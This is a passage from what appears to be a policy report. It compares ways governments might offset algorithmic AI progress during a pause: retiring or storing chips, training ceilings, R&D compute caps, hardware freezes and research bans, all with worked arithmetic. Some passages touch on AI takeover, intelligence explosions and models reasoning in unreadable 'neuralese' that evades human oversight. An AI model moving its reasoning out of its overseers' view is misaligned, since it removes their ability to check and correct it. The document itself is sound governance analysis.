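That exchange points to the likely conditions for large removals. No government will destroy two thirds of its data centres because of a forecast about algorithms. But if a disaster or a series of alarming failures had already persuaded the United States and China to halt AI development, the added cost of removing chips would look smaller, since owners would already have lost much of the value they expected. Removing a third of the stock a year, the rate for a *g* of 1.5, is then conceivable, but removing two thirds would take more fear than any government has yet shown.

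### Chips in storage

Owners and governments would both prefer to switch chips off and store them, because storage avoids a permanent loss and can be reversed if the danger passes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes storage as an option for chips that are not safe to use, and notes that inspectors can verify that chips are powered off once countries have gathered them in declared facilities. The commentary adds that gathering chips this way would make them easier to destroy later.

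But a stored chip still belongs to the installed base, because someone can switch it on again. Suppose *g* is 3 and governments follow the schedule for three years by storing chips instead of destroying them. Owners would be running 3.7 of the original 100 units, and almost all of the other 96.3 would be in warehouses. Effective compute in use would stay at its original level while the pause held. If the pause broke down and owners reinstalled everything, it would rise to 2,700 units, whereas it would have stayed at 100 if the chips had been destroyed.

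Storage could preserve the chips better than ordinary use. Chips that are switched off and kept dry avoid the heat that wore out Titan's GPUs, and each one can serve as a spare part. A country that abandoned the pause would have to wait only as long as it took to reconnect them. The reader who proposed destroying the chips and dismantling the factories estimated that the same country might then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models.

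Stored chips also preserve the balance of power from before the pause. In the AI Futures Project's plan, countries keep some chips in what Forethought calls cold storage, where the agreed destruction would not reach them. These chips are divided in the same proportions as before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040 the plan would have given China more than half as much running compute as the United States. If both sides then destroyed their running chips, China would again have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. Forethought thinks this would make China less willing to carry out the destruction. A retirement treaty that counted stored chips as retired would create the same problem, since the country with the most chips in storage would have the least to fear if the treaty broke down.

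Better locks might change this. Engineers are trying to develop chips that stop working without permission from an outside authority. The commentary on the draft treaty gives two to five more years of development as the most relevant estimate for versions that could resist a government trying to break them in secret. If governments stored chips while they waited and *g* were 3, each stored chip would be 9 to 243 times as useful by the time the locks were ready.

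Storage can still be useful as a short first step. Because nobody knows *g* precisely, a cautious government might remove 83% of its chips in the first year and then learn that 67% would have been enough. If it had stored the extra chips (about 4 million of a stock of 24 million), it could return them to their owners. It could keep each year's removed chips under guard until researchers had measured that year's algorithmic progress, and then destroy as many as were needed to offset it. Only the destroyed chips would count towards the retirement rate.

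## How retirement compares with other limits on AI capability

Retiring chips is one way governments could try to stop better algorithms from producing more capable models. They could also limit the supply of new chips, the size of a training run, the compute that researchers use or the research itself. The table sorts the main proposals by what they would limit.

| What the proposal limits | Who proposes it | Main terms |
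|---|---|---|
| New chips | Forethought | No new chips or chip factories |
| New chips | AI Futures Project | Growth of about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, under monitoring |
| Existing chips | Campaigners against the chip industry | Removal of AI chips and the factories that make them |
| Size of one training run | Scher and colleagues | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| R&D compute | Larsen and Dean | At most 15% of a company's compute |
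| Algorithms | Scher and colleagues | No research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI |

### A production halt, a one-off cut and yearly retirement

A production halt is the mildest of the limits on hardware, because nobody loses a chip they already own. Effective compute still grows by a factor of *g* every year. Governments could add a one-off cut, in which they remove a large share of the chips once and leave the rest alone. If they remove 90%, better algorithms make up for the loss after

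ln 10 / ln *g* years

This is 2.1 years if *g* is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, and 5.7 years if it is 1.5. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which gives 1.8 years.

The next table compares these policies with yearly retirement, showing effective compute as a multiple of its starting level. The figures were calculated for this report and assume that *g* stays constant at 3.

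| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production continues, and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 7.8 | 61 | 475 | 29,000 |
| Production halts | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 |
| Production halts, and governments remove 90% of chips at the start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24 |
| Production halts, and governments retire two thirds of chips every year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

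For the first 2.1 years, the one-off cut leaves less effective compute than yearly retirement, so the world would be safer with it if the pause broke down in that time. Governments would also need to win the political argument only once, though they would have to remove 21.6 million H100-equivalents at the start, compared with about 16 million over the first year of the yearly schedule. After 2.1 years, yearly retirement leaves less effective compute. Governments could keep offsetting better algorithms by making another 90% cut every 2.1 years, which amounts to yearly retirement in larger steps.

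A one-off cut achieves little unless production stops too. If factories kept expanding at their present pace, they would replace all 21.6 million H100-equivalents in about eight months.

The cut would take longer to offset if it slowed research. In the labour and compute model, a developer that loses 90% of its research chips improves its algorithms at 35% of the old speed. A *g* of 3 becomes about 1.5, and algorithms take 5.9 years to make up for the cut instead of 2.1.

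A forecaster used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to test a similar case, in which a leading developer's compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs was cut by 90% and then held constant. The developer took about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to the next as it would have with its original compute held constant, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

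Progress in this model at first falls to a tenth of its old speed, because the developer keeps its best model but can improve it only a tenth as fast. It then partly recovers as better algorithms make the remaining training compute more useful. If research depends only on compute, the lasting slowdown works out as

10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

As before, λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a λ of 0.4 and a β of 1, the slowdown is fivefold. The slowdown is 2.5-fold if ideas barely get harder to find, and approaches tenfold if they get harder very quickly.

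### Removing the factories as well

Some campaigners want governments to get rid of both AI chips and the factories that make them. Under one proposal, governments would buy out the companies, pay owners a premium for handing in unaccounted-for chips, and monitor the industry's former engineers so that nobody could rebuild it in secret.

The proposal relies on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, use lenses from a single German company, Zeiss. Supporters fear that without the proposal, governments might turn to mass surveillance if dangerous AI became cheap to build, or might bomb data centres after a disaster. They also think consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

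The plan is less clear about which factories would close. TSMC makes chips for phones and laptops as well as AI, and one reader asked whether the plan would shut it down entirely. The plan also gives no percentages or dates. In practice it is a single cut as close to 100% as governments can manage, so the time it gains depends on how many chips they miss. Closing the factories stops anyone from quickly replacing the lost chips.

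A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested a milder version, in which research continues but governments heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. For that to happen, algorithms would have to improve much more slowly than in the past. Even if governments cut the stock of chips a thousandfold, *g* would have to average 1.6 or less for the cut to last 15 years, and less than 1.3 for it to last 30.

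### A training ceiling that falls every year

Scher and colleagues would leave most chips in use and limit what developers do with them. Developers could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model and at most 10²³ FLOP to further train any model that existed before the treaty. The second limit matters because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can stop large modifications.

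A fixed ceiling works like a one-off cut. It immediately reduces the size of the largest legal run, and then algorithms gradually make up the difference. To keep the capability of the largest legal run flat, governments would have to divide the ceiling by *g* every year:

ceiling after *t* years = 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ

The permitted stock of chips follows the same formula under retirement, so in theory the two policies offset algorithmic progress equally well. They differ in how many chips still exist if the pause breaks down. The next table gives those numbers, which are also calculated, for a *g* of 3, a halt in production and a starting stock of 24 million H100-equivalents.

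| Years | Ceiling on one run (FLOP) | Chips left under retirement | Total effective compute with a falling ceiling | Total effective compute with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 24 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 million | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 million | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 890,000 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 300,000 | 81 | 1 |

While the pause holds, the ceiling has two advantages over retirement. It would stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the first day, whereas under retirement someone who gathered enough of the remaining chips could still do one six years later. Governments can also correct a ceiling more easily, because if they lower it too far, they can raise it again without having destroyed any chips.

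The difference is largest when algorithms improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. After a similar discovery, governments could immediately divide the ceiling by 7.2, but to offset it by retirement they would have to remove 86% of the remaining chips.

Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test models trained below the compute ceiling to see how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's head could change the limits at once for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft does not include a formula for lowering the ceiling, so either country could block a reduction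 by disputing the test results.

A falling ceiling also needs much more inspection than retirement. Inspectors need to check a destroyed chip once, but they have to know what a working chip is doing for as long as the treaty lasts. The draft suggests permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and repeating some of the declared work to confirm that it matches the records. Governments could also hinder training by connecting chips with slow cables, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. But that safeguard would fail if a developer found a way to train over slow connections.

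Both policies would eventually require inspectors to monitor some home computers, because the treaty's size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall as fast as the ceiling. After 4.2 years at a *g* of 3, the ceiling would be 10²² FLOP and the size limit 0.16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so some home computers would exceed that limit.

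A training ceiling also does not limit how many copies of existing models people run. Under the treaty, owners could use every monitored chip to run models for customers, while retiring chips would reduce both the number of copies running and the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues accept the lack of a limit on copies because they did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

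### Letting compute grow under a threat of destruction

Under Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the world's stock of AI chips would grow rather than shrink. The United States and China would monitor each other's chips while the stock grew about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with 2.6-fold a year now, and then 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year until 2040. In the scenario, the United States alone may have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 200 times the world's stock in mid-2026.

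Plan A favours raising capability with more chips rather than better algorithms, partly because chips are easier to control. Once someone publishes an algorithm, secret projects can use it and nobody can take it back. Forethought criticises Plan A but sees a major safety advantage in using more chips. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while those with fewer may need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read.

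According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would also raise a shared ceiling on capability at an agreed pace, because a deal with a fixed ceiling might not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The risk that a deal won't last is also a serious objection to retirement, since governments would have to keep to a ten-year schedule for the full ten years.

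The plan discourages cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The plan thus replaces gradual retirement with the threat of losing almost all chips in a few hours.

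Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Detecting a violation or carrying out the destruction might take days, by which time the cheating country could have copied its best models elsewhere. The other country might also decide not to act, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it could expect to lose its own. Fear of retaliation, which discourages both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence, would here protect the cheating country.

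If the threat failed, the extra chips would make the outcome worse. Forethought estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one without the plan. By 2040 the stock of chips would have grown another hundredfold and an explosion would be roughly 600 times as fast, so one that would have lasted a year could be over in less than a day.

The estimate assumes that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so removing 90% of chips would make one about five times slower. That is close to the sixfold slowdown in the forecaster's test, but both results come from the same family of models, so neither independently confirms the other. Better algorithms would offset some of the slowdown if the pause lasted several years before breaking down.

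The reviewer who doubted that a research ban could slow progress tenfold also questions whether speed is the main danger. The reviewer thinks the risk depends more on how much people know about making AI safe by the time the explosion begins, and each year of delay should add to that knowledge. The reviewer also suggests that people and AI systems might choose to go more slowly than their chips allow. The first point is a good reason not to judge Plan A by speed alone. The second is less convincing for a pause that has just collapsed, because each country would fear that the other was about to win.

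Forethought suggests freezing hardware instead of retiring chips. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. Physical compute would stay flat, but effective compute would still grow. Better software could leak to secret projects, so Forethought recommends stronger security and algorithms that work well only in very large clusters or on specialised chips.

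Forethought's main argument for freezing first is that governments could change their minds. If software proved too dangerous a way to make progress, they could build more chips, although that would take time. If they built the chips first and later wanted to reverse that, they would have to persuade people to destroy them. Forethought leans towards a freeze but is not sure which plan is safer.

The same reasoning favours a freeze over immediate retirement, since a government can destroy a chip later but can't restore one it has destroyed. But a government that waited and then decided to retire chips would have to remove a larger share of them at the start.

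### Limiting the compute used for research

Larsen and Dean would limit how AI companies use their chips without reducing the number of chips. From January 2027, companies would use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities R&D, which covers experiments, data generation, training and any internal use of AI that helps make models more capable. In their illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work and 19% for serving customers. Under the cap, it would move most of its research chips to serving customers, safety research and checking for misuse.

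Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the results. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak for companies determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%.

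Capping the share of compute used for research at 15%, down from 64%, would reduce R&D compute 4.3-fold. If companies still used 64% of their compute for research, governments would have to remove 77% of the chips to get the same reduction. In the labour and compute model, either policy would slow algorithmic progress to about half its former speed and reduce a *g* of 3 to about 1.8. The cap would not require destroying any chips, and it would leave companies more computing power to sell.

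But the cap limits only a share of a company's compute, and the total can keep growing. If the total grew 2.6-fold a year, 15% of it after about 18 months would be as much compute as 64% was at the start. A production halt would prevent this. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They recommend using the year to prepare a more lasting agreement, such as Plan A or the treaty of Scher and colleagues.

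AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stricter split of companies' compute. At least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research that the companies publish, which leaves 5% for other work. Publication would discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, because their competitors would get the results for free. The AI Futures Project still assumes that this safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. According to the labour and compute model, algorithmic progress at a company that now spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D would fall to about 43% of its old speed, and a *g* of 3 would become 1.6.

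Another of the project's ideas would limit AI labour by requiring that any model used for AI research had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improved, the more this would hold researchers back, since a nine-month-old model would be further behind. In contrast, retiring chips reduces how many AI researchers companies can run but lets them use their best model on the chips that remain.

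Several of these proposals aim to slow progress at particular moments rather than from the start. The AI Futures Project criticises fixed shares because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. Time gained later is more valuable, because progress is then more dangerous and AI is better able to help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a similar case against pauses. It recommends adjustable limits on R&D compute and a tax on deploying AI based on its capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, would wait until automated research passed a defined risk threshold and then encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work.

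Retirement is badly suited to slowing development for a year or two. At a *g* of 3, two thirds of all removals fall in the first year, and governments can't return the chips when they are ready to let AI advance again. A cap on research shares is better for a short slowdown because it can change from one reporting period to the next, but a government could also abandon it just as quickly.

### Limiting the algorithms themselves

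Governments would not need to offset better algorithms if they could stop researchers from finding them. Carlsmith (2026) explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that most plans start with compute instead because research is harder to monitor and prevent. As research continues, any chips that escape control become more powerful. Carlsmith expects this to limit how long an agreement between distrustful countries can last.

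Scher and colleagues would restrict research anyway. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of forbidden research. The ban would also cover research on more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered sites. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

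People who discussed *AI 2040* disagreed about whether this should extend to publishing. One argued that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another thought this unlikely because around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. A third pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised the research, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could use it in secret.

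If such a method exists, neither retirement nor a training ceiling would help much, because both depend on dangerous AI needing many chips. For more ordinary progress, a research ban makes both policies easier. If the ban reduced *g* from 3 to 1.5, the falling ceiling would take 11.4 years to reach 10²² FLOP instead of 4.2.

### No plan sets a yearly retirement rate

None of these plans sets a share of chips for governments to retire each year. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on hardware, but its rules on destroying hardware serve other purposes.

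Article V requires inspectors to certify the destruction of any chip that an owner gives up. Until they do, even a broken chip counts as a working one, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. A retirement programme would need rules like these, but Article V doesn't require owners to destroy any chips. Article VII requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, which puts the chips in storage rather than retiring them.

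Article VI lets factories make AI chips only if inspectors can monitor them. The council may also limit total yearly production, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Even the strictest such limit would not offset algorithmic progress that the research ban failed to stop.

The treaty requires large-scale removal only when a country leaves. Article XV gives a departing country 12 months to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that left to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to refuse. The draft cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons programme.

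Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips from the start. They agree that this would lengthen the time a defector needs, but only "absent algorithmic advancements". They do not think the benefit clearly outweighs the drawbacks as long as inspectors can track chips and verify their use. Their treaty also bans the research that would make yearly retirement necessary. If both the monitoring and the ban worked, retiring chips each year would add little. It would matter most if research continued or governments did not trust the inspections.

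Earlier arms treaties specified how many weapons to eliminate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to scrap by name, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Their limits were fixed, whereas a retirement treaty would need a new limit every year, based on the latest estimate of *g*. The tests that Scher and colleagues propose for adjusting their training ceiling could provide that estimate, but both countries would have to accept the result before destroying any chips.
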